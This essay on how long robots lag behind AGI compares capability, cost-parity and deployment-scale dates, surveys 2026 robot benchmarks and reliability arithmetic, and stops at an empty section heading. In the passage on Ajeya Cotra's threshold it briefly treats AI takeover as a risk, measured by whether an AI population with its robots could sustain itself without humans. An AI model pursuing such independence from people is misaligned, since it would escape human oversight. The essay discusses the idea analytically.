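# How Long Robots Lag Behind AGI: Capability, Cost-Parity and Deployment-Scale Definitions

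## What the robotics lag is and the three dates it can end on

The robotics lag is the time between the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the mental work people do, and some stated milestone in robotics. Forecasters usually give it in years. The lag matters because so much work is manual. A reader commenting on Second Thoughts, Steve Newman's newsletter about the future of AI, estimated that industries heavy in physical labour make up more than a quarter of American GDP. Two forecasters who agree on everything that will happen after AGI can still quote different lags if they measure to different milestones.

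Suppose that, some time after AGI, a laboratory builds a robot that can do any manual job a person can do, but it costs $1,000 an hour to run and only one exists. An engineer might well say the lag is over, since a machine can now do the work. An employer who pays people $30 an hour would say it isn't over until the robot's hourly cost has fallen by a factor of more than thirty. An economist would also say it isn't over, because one robot is too few to affect the economy noticeably, even if it were free to run. Working all 8,760 hours of the year, it would replace only four or five full-time employees.

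Nobody in this story has made a mistake. They need separate names for what they are talking about. Write A for the date of AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work a person could do remotely, with no body implied. The robotics milestones then have these dates:

| Date | What happens | Lag from AGI |
|---|---|---|
| C, the capability date | Robots can first do a stated set of human physical tasks to a stated standard, at any cost | C − A |
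| P, the cost-parity date | Robots do those tasks for no more than a stated human worker costs, for the same quantity and quality of work | P − A |
| S, the deployment-scale date | Enough robots are at work to pass a stated economic threshold | S − A |

A lag always runs from A. The time between two robotics dates is a gap, so P − C and S − P are gaps, and the longest lag is a sum:

S − A = (C − A) + (P − C) + (S − P)

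Suppose robots become capable (C) two years after AGI, reach cost parity (P) six years after it and reach scale (S) twelve years after it. Two, six and twelve years are then all correct answers to how long robots lag behind AGI. For a given set of tasks, C cannot come after P, because a robot that does a job for less than a worker's wage can do the job. S, however, can come before P, because a government or a firm short of workers may buy robots that cost more than people do.

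None of the three dates is defined in terms of humanoids, robots shaped roughly like a human body. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects machines of other shapes and points out that a tool can be attached directly to a robotic arm, with no hand to grip it. In McKinsey's *The turning point for real-world robotics*, the roboticist Daniela Rus thinks specialised robots are more likely to take on more work for now, because humanoids are so complex. A forecast about humanoids alone may therefore give a later C than a forecast about robots in general.

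Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, is partly a way of teaching robots. People steer robotic arms, often through virtual reality, so that a system can record what good behaviour looks like, as Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* explains. Teleoperation can also put robots to work early. RethinkX's *Myth*, from a think tank that argues for rapid disruption of labour by machines, emphasises this use, in which the human supplies the intelligence that the onboard AI does not yet have. If enough robots worked this way, S could come before A and the lag would be negative. The forecaster has to say whether such robots should count. They show what the body can do, but with one operator to each robot, an hour of robot work still takes an hour of a person's time.

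The stock of robots is the number in use, and the flow is the number made per year. Binder projects the flow, which would go from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years of AGI. If factories make 10 million robots a year and each robot lasts five years, the stock will reach 50 million, but only after five years.

The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time production doubles. At a learning rate r, n doublings multiply the cost by (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 20% and the whole $1,000 an hour falls at this rate, reaching $30 takes nearly sixteen doublings. Starting from one robot, that means building more than 50,000 of them. Robots may therefore not reach cost parity until many have been built.

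### What a forecaster has to settle first

"Any manual job a person can do" is nearly useless as a test because it doesn't specify how reliably, quickly or cheaply a robot must do the job. A 2026 review of robot performance by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, looked separately at reliability, speed, cost and transfer, which is the ability to adapt to new objects and surroundings. It found that navigation robots, such as those that deliver food or inspect infrastructure, were already in commercial use, while most tasks that involve handling or assembling objects remained largely in the lab. A robot that succeeds in a demonstration may fail in deployment, so C can come years earlier if it is defined by demonstrations rather than dependable work.

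In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of household chores that he thought were beyond current robots, including opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. Three and a half months later the startup Physical Intelligence announced that its robot had done ten of them. However, Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* reports that the researchers had first controlled a robot through each task many times. Turning a sock inside out took 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data. Robots can therefore turn socks inside out if the standard allows eight hours of demonstrations for that one chore, but this does not settle whether they can do it in an unfamiliar house without those demonstrations.

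C also depends on the standard set for the robot's body. In *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be* (Am I Stronger Yet), Newman imagined a modest machine, perhaps with its computer outside the body on a radio link and a battery pack that needs swapping every hour, and judged it good enough for most occupations. A standard that requires human endurance puts C later than Newman's does.

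The length of the lag also depends on which tasks robots must be able to do. *The AI industrial explosion, part 5* considers an economy that only produces more of itself, and sorts the labour it would need. About a third requires movement and manual dexterity, 8% is perceptual work such as reading instruments, and 6% is operating machines like cranes and cars. The rest could be done remotely or would not be needed. These shares are rough, because they rest on the essay's own sorting of job activities. The list leaves out waiters, doctors and babysitters, so a forecaster interested in industrial growth can ignore those jobs, but one who means "everything people do with their bodies" has to wait until robots can do them too. Survey respondents can be sensitive to such wording even where logic suggests they should not be. In a 2023 survey described in *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted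 a 50% chance of*, the median date was 2047 for AI that can do any task and 2116 for AI that can do any occupation.

For P the forecaster must also pick a worker. Most people earn between a few dollars and a few hundred dollars an hour, on Newman's figures, so the same robot can be cheaper than a surgeon and more expensive than a farmhand. A robot may also do more or less in an hour than a person, so the useful unit is the human-equivalent hour, the amount of acceptable work one person does in an hour. A robot that costs $20 an hour, works at half human speed and spoils a tenth of its output costs 20 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9), or about $44, per human-equivalent hour. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker and pays for itself in six weeks. The robot's price equals 1,000 hours of wages, which is about six weeks at 168 hours a week, but this holds only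 if the robot is exactly as productive as the person at every hour of the day and electricity, computing and repairs cost nothing.

Newman notes that when demand exceeds supply, the price of a machine rises above what it costs to make and run. He prefers to treat cost and availability separately, and under that convention P could pass while employers still found robots too expensive to hire.

The threshold for S depends on what the forecaster is worried or hopeful about. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposed a demanding one at the start of 2026. It requires a population of AIs, together with the chips, power plants and robots that support it, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. She says explicitly that this depends on deployment as well as capability. If AIs could run power plants through robots but people still did the job themselves, the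 threshold would not be met. She considers this dependence on deployment an advantage for judging whether AI could take over the world. A labour economist would presumably choose a different threshold, such as a share of hours worked, and get a different date.

### Where the clock starts

A also moves with the definition of AGI. Early descriptions of a generally intelligent machine included physical work. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* cites Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would soon read Shakespeare and grease a car, and the later "coffee test", which a machine passes by going into a stranger's home and making a pot of coffee. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to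 mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. The robotics lag therefore exists partly because the definition narrowed, since a machine that met the earlier descriptions would already be able to do physical work.

Many current definitions of AGI don't require physical ability, so the robotics lag starts early under them. A document from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, uses "AGI" to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for it with the kinds of cognitive tests psychologists give to people. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which takes a similar approach, concedes that a system could score 95% on such an evaluation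 and still lack motor control, a sense of touch or the ability to navigate a real building. Under definitions like these, all the work of robotics may still remain when AGI arrives.

Other writers include physical work in AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition based on "cognitive tasks" seems to exclude physical tasks like locomotion, and so is not really general. Third Way, an American think tank, noted in *Are robots the new chatbots* (2025) that some people regard embodied AI as a prerequisite for AGI. Economists often use AGI to cover all work. In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo treats AGI as making it feasible to perform all economically valuable work using compute, and *What will remain for people to do* defines it as machines that perform all economically useful tasks more productively than humans.

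Under an inclusive definition like this, A cannot come before C, so the capability lag is zero by definition, or negative if robots master manual work before AI masters the rest. Suppose, again with invented dates, that AI can do all remote work in 2030 and all manual work in 2034. The capability lag is four years under METR's definition and zero under the economists' definition. Anyone who reads "robots will arrive with AGI" therefore needs to know whether the claim is a prediction or just follows from how the writer defines AGI.

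Some definitions fall in between. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system with no body could meet that definition if manual work makes up less than half of the total by value. Binder's definition requires AGI to do the work humans can do "at a competitive cost". An AI system that costs $1,000 an hour would not meet that requirement for most jobs, so his definition makes A later and P − A shorter.

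Another difficulty is that operating a robot can itself be remote work, since people already drive vehicles, run factory equipment and perform surgery from a distance. Binder therefore argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and *The AI industrial explosion, part 5* makes the same case at more length, partly in the same words. On this view, doing all remote work already takes real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning. People become passable at operating a new machine within hours and proficient within months, and a system with those skills could learn in much the same way. Leaving machine operation out of the definition, the argument goes, would "gerrymander" it. If this is right, C − A could be very short for any job that a human operator can already do through an existing machine. The argument applies less to jobs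 for which no adequate machine exists. The essay also grants that the large models that supply high-level judgement are too slow to run the fast control loop that dexterous work needs, although it doubts that this is a hard limit.

That is a good reason to leave bodies out of A. The argument then becomes a claim about the length of C − A, which evidence can support or undermine, whereas a broader definition would decide it in advance. *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)* (2024), an essay by the roboticist Eric Jang, distinguishes "disembodied AGI" from "robotic AGI" and predicts that they will happen at roughly the same time, on the premise that robotics and language models face the same engineering and infrastructure problems and that the hardware is ready. This prediction also puts the lag at about zero, but events could prove it wrong.

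### Newman's map of the rollout

Newman had set out much of this problem by 2023 in *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?*, a response to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. That paper's forecast was for the mass availability of human-level robots at under $25 an hour, which combines capability, cost and scale into one event. Newman wondered whether that was the right criterion. He asked whether we have AGI once a single disembodied mind occupies a whole data centre, or only when a factory owner can order a thousand affordable androids and get them promptly.

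He offered ten parameters instead of a threshold: cost, availability, quality, independence from human help, speed, training status, real-world applicability, reliability (with safety and security), physicality, and adoption. Physicality covers both whether robot bodies exist and what they can do, from basic tasks in controlled settings to surgery or supervising a playground. Physicality, quality, independence and reliability together specify the standard that C requires. Cost and speed bear on P. Availability and adoption both bear on S, but they are worth keeping separate, as he does, because a million finished robots that regulators keep off building sites are available but not adopted.

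The $1,000-an-hour robot is adapted from this essay. Newman described an AGI that would be a "laboratory curiosity" at $1,000 an hour and "profoundly transformative" at $1 an hour. Computing hardware's performance per dollar was improving by about 27% a year and algorithms were doubling in efficiency every nine months, which together cut the cost of a given level of AI about tenfold every two years. At that rate, going from $1,000 to $1 would take three tenfold drops, or six years. Newman warned that it could take longer, since the first AGI might cost more than $1,000 an hour and the trends might not hold.

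Newman's calculation covers only computing, so it needs amending before it can be applied to robots. Motors, gears and hands do not get cheaper when algorithms improve, so a forecaster estimating P has to know how a robot's hourly cost is split between computing and the body. If computing is $990 and the body is $10, six years on Newman's trend brings the total to about $11, which would interest most employers in rich countries. If the split is $500 and $500, the total after six years is still just over $500, which would interest hardly any.

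Newman concluded that an estimate of AGI's arrival should give "a map of the rollout, not a single date", and that the relevant point on the map depends on the question. For someone worried about an engineered pathogen, that point might be when one laboratory has a few expert-level systems. Massive change to the whole economy would take many millions of instances, probably with bodies. He expected the rollout from the first instance in a lab to broad deployment to take years and "probably decades".

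Later, in Second Thoughts, he wrote that highly capable robots would follow AI that can do most knowledge work "within a few years at most". This remark is about C − A, or something near it, while the earlier one covers the whole period up to S, so he may not have changed his mind even though the two estimates appear to differ by a decade or more. When a reader asked how plausible "a few years" was, Newman gave three reasons: robot software was improving quickly with the methods that had worked for language models, AI good enough for knowledge work would speed robotics up further, and investors would invest heavily once general robots seemed within reach. He added that this was "all handwaving", and that he was unclear about the state of the hardware.

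## Capability: when robots can first do human physical work

The capability date, C, depends on five settings: the share of human physical tasks that robots must be able to do, how often they must succeed, how fast they must work compared with a person, how long they must run without help, and whether they may train in the same surroundings first. C is the first date on which robots meet all five at once. A company can truthfully report a high success rate from one test, a high speed from another and work in an unfamiliar kitchen from a third, even if no robot has done all three together. Making a setting stricter either delays C or leaves it unchanged.

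If one successful demonstration is enough, robots were able to fold laundry by the end of 2025. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported that a robot had learned to fold an inside-out T-shirt, one of the chores on Benjie Holson's list. Holson requires only an uncut video and lets robots take ten times as long as a person.

Reliable operation is harder. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) includes an account by Weave, a robotics firm whose robots use Physical Intelligence's model to fold customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. Remote specialists still stepped in when a robot could not produce a presentable fold. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that robots worked without human help 92% of the time, which means they needed help for nearly five minutes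 in every hour. A forecaster who requires a full shift without help would say that these robots could not yet fold laundry.

A robot with general competence at laundry could fold whatever is in the basket, in a home it has never seen. The humanoid maker Figure came closest to testing this in September 2026, when it had its robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. Figure reported these results itself, and towels are easier to fold than shirts. By this standard, robots have not yet reached the capability date for laundry.

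### Why the capability lag might be short

Binder's case for a short capability lag, part of which has already come up, rests on three premises:

1. AGI can do all the work that people can do remotely.
2. Operating a machine from a distance is remote work.
3. Existing machines could do most physical tasks if someone competent operated them.

By the definition of A, AGI can do remote work. It follows that robots will be able to do most physical tasks as soon as someone connects AGI to the machines. A long lag would have to come from the difficulty of operating the machines, from the machines themselves, or from the tasks outside that majority.

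Counting machine operation as remote work makes the arrival of AGI later, because an AI that can write software and do a company's accounts but cannot steer a crane from a control room has not reached A. A forecaster who expects AGI soon because AI is getting good at office work can't also assume that the AI will know how to operate a crane, unless the two skills develop together.

Language models' coding and robot-control skills improve together only loosely. Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, compared 21 language models in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) and found that the better coders were usually better at controlling robots (rank correlation 0.81). The newest models break the pattern. Between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose by 7 points and the robot rating by 317, on a scale where 400 points means ten times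 the odds of outscoring a rival. Between Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, coding rose by 20 points and the robot rating by only 70. Playground believes that some laboratories have begun to train their models specifically for robots, but says public results can't confirm this. If so, robot control needs its own training, which laboratories could provide well before or well after their models can do all office work.

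Engineers already get around the slowness of large models by dividing the work. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Physical Intelligence model in which a higher-level policy chooses the next subtask, such as opening the fridge door, and a much smaller component turns it into movement. That component plans 50 steps at a time, about a second of motion on most of the company's robots, and was trained to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds. An AGI could presumably choose the subtasks and leave the movement to a small, fast component.

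Binder's main evidence that robot hardware is good enough for human physical work is teleoperation. In a Wall Street Journal test, a remote operator steered NEO, a humanoid made by the company 1X, through loading a dishwasher, fetching a bottle and folding laundry. Understanding AI draws a similar conclusion from Tesla's 2024 demonstration, where the Optimus robots that served drinks were apparently under remote control, so the hardware was good enough to tend a bar but the software was not. Binder concedes that such demonstrations cover light work done slowly, and that nobody shows a humanoid digging or using power tools. He thinks this reflects the makers' choice to build for homes rather than a limit of the hardware, since industrial arms already lift as much as 2,300 kg.

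### Which physical tasks an industrial economy needs

Whether machines can do "most" physical tasks depends on which tasks the economy requires. Binder calculated the shares given earlier for an economy that makes only more of itself. He started with US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and replaced human labour with the chips and robots he estimated would do the same work. From this he worked out which industries, and so which occupations, such an economy would need. He then used O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves, to break the jobs down into activities, weighted each activity by the number of people who do it, and sorted the activities by what it would take to automate them.

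| Kind of work | Share of labour | What would do it, given AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible remotely | about 53% | Software with no body |
| Perception, such as reading instruments | 8% | Fixed sensors, or cheap drones that carry them |
| Operating machines | 6% | Sensors on the existing machine, with AI at the controls |
| Manual work in factories | 16–17% | Robotic arms, simple grippers and wheeled carriers |
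| Manual work outdoors | about 11% | Construction machines, many of which nobody has designed yet |
| Manual installation, maintenance and repair | about 6% | Mobile machines with a somewhat human shape |

The bottom three rows divide the 33% that is manual using Binder's split by occupation, which is approximate. A factory worker who spends an hour a day repairing machines counts entirely as a factory worker, so the repair row may be too small, although some of what maintenance staff do is routine servicing that would be easy to automate.

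Factories are a favourable setting for robots because millions of robotic arms already work in them. These arms repeat fixed movements, and setting one up costs several times as much as the arm itself because engineers must plan every motion in advance. An AGI could plan the motions and change them on the spot. The exception is routing flexible parts such as wires. Machines can cut, strip and crimp the wires for a car's wiring harness, but none can lay out a whole harness.

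Outdoor work weakens the premise that existing machines are enough. Binder says that no off-the-shelf robot does general construction work, and argues that nobody has had a reason to build one while there was nothing clever enough to control it. He says he has not graded each construction task by how close machines are to doing it, which he considers the rigorous approach. He judges that the work is coarse, the pieces are large and ordinary engineering will be enough. He may well be right, but this changes the premise from "existing machines can do it" to "engineers could soon design machines that can". The time spent on design and testing would then count towards C − A, unless that work happened before AGI.

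Binder worries most about installation, maintenance and repair. Breakdowns are not routine, and the person fixing one has to work around whatever is in the way, sometimes fitting a connector behind a panel by feel. He suggests avoiding much of this work by building whole power rooms in factories and shipping them as units, having machines swap out failed modules so they can be repaired on a bench, and designing new equipment so that robots can reach it. He guesses that if everything had to be automated today, a few percent of tasks could not be, and a larger share could be automated only awkwardly.

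A few percent of the tasks could still require a lot of people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, pointed out that if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, somebody has to be there, and the same is true of telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world. So robots may be able to do 95% of Binder's tasks soon after AGI and 100% only much later. 95% would be enough for Binder, because people could do the rest while the economy expanded, but Cotra's threshold, an AI population that survives without humans, requires nearly 100%.

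### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, who has been building humanoids since 1992, thinks that present robots will not become dexterous at all. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he notes that Figure and Tesla are betting on training robots with large amounts of video of human hands, hoping to repeat what big datasets did for speech recognition, image labelling and language models. He argues that in those three cases engineers had already worked out how to capture the right signal. Speech systems, for instance, process sound with methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, which we can't record, store or play back.

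Brooks also argues that dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. He describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles it once she has it, and takes about four times as long. If dexterity depends this much on touch, video lacks an essential part of the data, and collecting more video won't supply it.

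Binder agrees that robot hands are much worse than human hands but doubts that most work requires hands as good as ours. People who have lost their arms work in farming, welding and construction using split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers operated by a cable and provide almost no sense of touch. People with numb fingertips grip too hard and fumble quick movements, but they can still lift a glass filled to the brim without spilling it.

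The match experiment supports both men, because the woman lit the match but at a quarter of normal speed. She would pass under Holson's rules, which allow ten times the human time, but fail if C requires human speed. Much of the disagreement about touch is therefore about how fast the robot must be. The woman also had advantages over a robot with only cameras. Brooks mentions that she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles, and she had learned to handle matches with all her senses working. But Clara Collier, who chaired the discussion between Cotra and Lee, had seen people argue that robots could make up for poor touch with sensors people don't have, such as infrared, much as self-driving cars add lidar to cameras.

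Brooks and Binder also answer different questions. Brooks asks whether today's methods will teach today's humanoids dexterity, and Binder asks what robot bodies could do if AGI controlled them. Video could be a poor way to teach dexterity even if a two-fingered gripper is a good tool. Brooks's estimate of more than ten years is for the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity. Because it involves cost and starts in 2025, it is not an estimate of C − A.

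He used Holson's chores to illustrate how far robots had to go. Physical Intelligence's success with most of them, using cameras and simple grippers, is evidence against the claim that robots can't learn such skills without touch. It is weaker evidence about dependable dexterity, because the company's average success rate was 52%. (Brooks has a stake in the matter, since his company builds wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. Physical Intelligence has an obvious stake too.)

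The company could not do two of the top-level chores because of its robot's hardware. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool. *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reports that less than four months later, the Chinese developer Xingdong Era claimed to have peeled an orange with robotic hands and no tools. Hardware limits what a robot can do, but different hardware can remove those limits fairly quickly.

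### If the bodies are good enough, where are the remote workers?

Teleoperated robot workers are rare, which seems to count against the premise that existing robot hardware is good enough for human physical work. People already have general intelligence, and plenty of them would steer a robot for a dollar an hour. If the hardware were adequate, one might expect companies to have hired millions of them.

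However, an employer compares costs as well as abilities. Suppose the dollar-an-hour operator works through the robot at a quarter of human speed. Replacing one hour of work by someone paid $30 an hour then takes four hours and $4 in wages. That leaves $26, or $6.50 for each hour the robot runs, to pay for the machine, its repairs and the connection. A robot that can do the job but often breaks down could easily cost more than that. The shortage of remote workers is therefore good evidence that teleoperated robots have not reached cost parity, but much weaker evidence about C, which ignores cost.

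Teleoperators also work under a handicap. In the original challenge, which appeared in IEEE Spectrum's *humanoid robot olympics*, Holson noted that nobody could yet give them anything close to a hand's sense of touch. He guessed from videos that robots were precise to within one to three centimetres. An AI wired directly to the motors would avoid some of this handicap, but it would lack the same sensors.

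A test by Physical Intelligence helps to separate the limits of the operator from those of the robot's body. The company had its π0.7 model fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the model had no folding data. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the model succeeded 80% of the time, matching experienced teleoperators who were trying the task on that robot for the first time. Replacing the AI with a person would therefore not have helped, at least at first. The teleoperators would probably have improved with practice, so the result does not show that the arms had reached their limit.

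Cotra asked Lee whether humanoids are not very useful because they have "bad bodies" or "bad brains". She leans towards brains, while Lee blames bodies, partly for their hands and partly for their endurance. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. But if the definition of C allows any cost, spare robots can replace those that are charging or broken, so poor endurance mostly delays cost parity rather than C. Lee himself said that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, though machines might first need to be redesigned with bigger knobs.

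Tests that keep the body fixed support Cotra's view, at least for light work. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment by the group Robocurve in which OpenAI's Astra directed robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With software that let it adjust speeds and send several commands in one reply, it succeeded in all ten, with a median time of four minutes. Ten attempts is a small sample, but neither the arms nor the model had changed, so some of the trouble with "brains" evidently lies in the connection between the model and the motors.

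There is little evidence about when robots will be able to do heavy or forceful work. Binder points out that weak software hides the limits of hardware and discourages companies from building better hardware, since a robot body is useless without software that can control it.

### What robots could do by late 2026

The most dependable results come from robots that do one job in one place. Ultra, another of Physical Intelligence's customers, had a robot pack orders in a live warehouse for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with staff stepping in remotely when it got stuck. RoboHorizon gives the packing rate as 165 items an hour. Ultra and Weave got better results when Physical Intelligence added each company's data to the model's initial training. For Weave, this cut missed grasps by 42% and halved the number of human interventions.

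A single model can now do several difficult jobs without separate training for each. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and it matched earlier models that its developer had trained for each task. It completed more tasks per hour than those models when building boxes and folding varied laundry. It also followed most instructions correctly when given sequences of three to six in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data.

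π0.7 was much worse at working out an unfamiliar job on its own. When it had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it succeeded 5% of the time alone and 95% of the time with a person talking it through the steps, as Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports. Even the 95% may overstate its ability, because The Decoder found that the training data included a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task. The gap between 5% and 95% gives some support to the view that robots will lag only briefly behind AGI, because an AGI should be good at breaking a job into steps. Customers were still adapting Physical Intelligence's models to their own work in October 2026, when the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets them upload data and fine-tune a model for each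 application.

General language models, which control robots by writing code, have moved into robotics quickly. By late November 2026 they held the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed for robots. The leader's odds of outscoring π0, the best system of October 2024, had doubled about every five months for two years and then about every five weeks from September. These odds only compare one system with another, so they can rise sharply while both still fail at most tasks. On the hardest tasks of RoboDojo-RC, a test with real robots, the top language model fully finished one in ten, and each success took about half an hour. Playground projects that this success rate will rise to nine in ten within a year if the pace since September holds, or to about a quarter at the slower two-year pace. The faster projection relies on only three months of data.

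In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ran an independent test in which nine language models directed a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100 and completed 61 of its 100 attempts, while Google's best entry, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 46.2. All nine models steered through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. Grasping was the usual problem, and the models that moved a box to a shelf did so by pressing it between the robot's palms. Simulators reproduce contact poorly, so real hands might do better or worse, but Epoch AI found the same contrast between moving around and handling things in commercial robots.

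Rankings like these depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined GPT-6 Astra's brief lead on an earlier leaderboard, the simulated version of RoboDojo. Astra excelled at tasks that needed some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as putting tubes in a rack. Specialised robot models did the opposite, so another model might have won if a couple more of the 42 tasks had required precision. Test tasks are also short. Understanding AI notes that the most impressive demonstrations involve jobs that take a person several minutes at most, whereas rebuilding an engine takes hours and requires the robot to keep track of what it has already done.

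Benjie Holson thought home robots were 15 years away when he wrote his first list of robot tasks, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, he says robots finished nearly all of that list about 15 months sooner than he expected. He credits current robots with "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". His harder second list includes hammering in a nail, putting a cover on a duvet and separating an egg with its own shell. He also added a ketchup spill that must leave no residue, after commenters complained that robots in the first round had waved the sponge about without cleaning much.

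### From 99% to 99.99%

A robot that packs 165 items an hour handles 1,320 in an eight-hour shift. If it succeeds 99% of the time, it fails about 13 times a shift, and somebody has to stay nearby. At 99.99%, it fails about once in seven or eight shifts. Long jobs also need high reliability because errors accumulate. A 20-step job succeeds 82% of the time if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and 99.8% of the time if each step succeeds 99.99% of the time.

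Going from 99% to 99.99% adds less than one percentage point to the success rate but requires failures to become a hundred times rarer. That is a larger reduction than going from Physical Intelligence's 52% to 99%, which makes failures 48 times rarer. A hundredfold reduction takes between six and seven halvings, so engineers would need almost seven years if they halved the failure rate every year, or twenty months if they halved it every three months. Nobody knows which pace to expect. Lee recalls that Waymo's driving software handled 99% of cases ten years ago and that it proved very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

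Progress can slow down because the remaining failures are rare and have little in common, so fixing one may not fix another. Understanding Robots describes a Fauna Robotics robot that could walk on almost anything except one thick, high-friction carpet. It also describes some older Agility Robotics machines that occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position. Rare failures also give engineers less to learn from. A robot that fails once in 10,000 attempts produces a hundredth as many failures to study, per attempt, as one that fails once in 100.

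Even a robot that succeeds 99.99% of the time needs a long test to prove it. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that a 90% success rate over 70 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 80.5% to 95.9%, at 95% confidence. If a robot completes n trials without failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 perfect trials, and below 0.01% about 30,000. At five minutes each, 30,000 trials would take one robot more than three months of continuous work. A hundred robots could finish in about a day, but engineers would have to repeat the test after every important change, and in more than one kind of building. AGI could help diagnose the failures, but engineers would still need to run the trials.

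On the other hand, it might make such reliability unnecessary for many jobs. Binder argues that a factory process that works 99.9% of the time is fine if the AI notices the exceptions and deals with them. If a robot fails in a fraction f of attempts and corrects a fraction r of its failures, its rate of uncorrected failures is f × (1 − r). A robot that fails 1% of the time and corrects 99% of its failures therefore leaves one uncorrected failure in 10,000 attempts. A robot can refold a badly folded towel, but it can't undo breaking a dish. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis gave the nine models it tested a dish and told them it was fragile, and seven of them broke it at least once.

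## Cost parity: when robot labour becomes cheaper than human labour

Robots reach cost parity, and so the date P, when this figure falls to what an employer pays a person for an hour of the same work:

Cost per human-equivalent hour = (purchase price ÷ lifetime hours + maintenance + energy + computing + supervision) ÷ output relative to a person

Each term in the brackets is a cost per hour of running the robot. The purchase price is divided by lifetime hours, so working two shifts a day instead of one halves the purchase cost per hour, provided the extra work doesn't wear the robot out sooner. Maintenance covers repairs and replacement parts. Energy adds very little. Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* puts the power draw of Tesla's Optimus at 0.3 kilowatts, which costs about 3 cents an hour in the United States. Computing covers only the AI run in a data centre, since the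 purchase price already includes any onboard chips.

The supervision cost per robot-hour is the hourly pay of the person who watches the robots and helps them when they get stuck, divided by the number of robots that person looks after. If supervisors earn $30 an hour, supervision costs $30 per robot-hour with one operator per robot, as in teleoperation, $3 with one for every ten robots, and 60 cents with one for every fifty. Shaun Edwards (2026), in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop*, thinks one person can supervise 50 or more.

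A robot's output relative to a person's depends on its speed, how much work it spoils and how long it sits idle. An unreliable robot costs more both because it needs more supervision and because it gets less done.

The formula has no term for integration, the work of fitting robots into a particular workplace. Engineers may have to connect the robots to warehouse software, rearrange equipment and pass a safety inspection. An employer pays for this once per site or per task, so it belongs inside the brackets, divided by the total hours that the robots sharing it will work. If integration costs $300,000 and each robot lasts 15,000 hours, it adds $2 an hour for a site with ten robots and $20 an hour for a site with one. The formula also omits interest, which is a smaller cost. Paying for a robot over three years at 5% a year adds about a tenth to its price.

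### An illustrative robot

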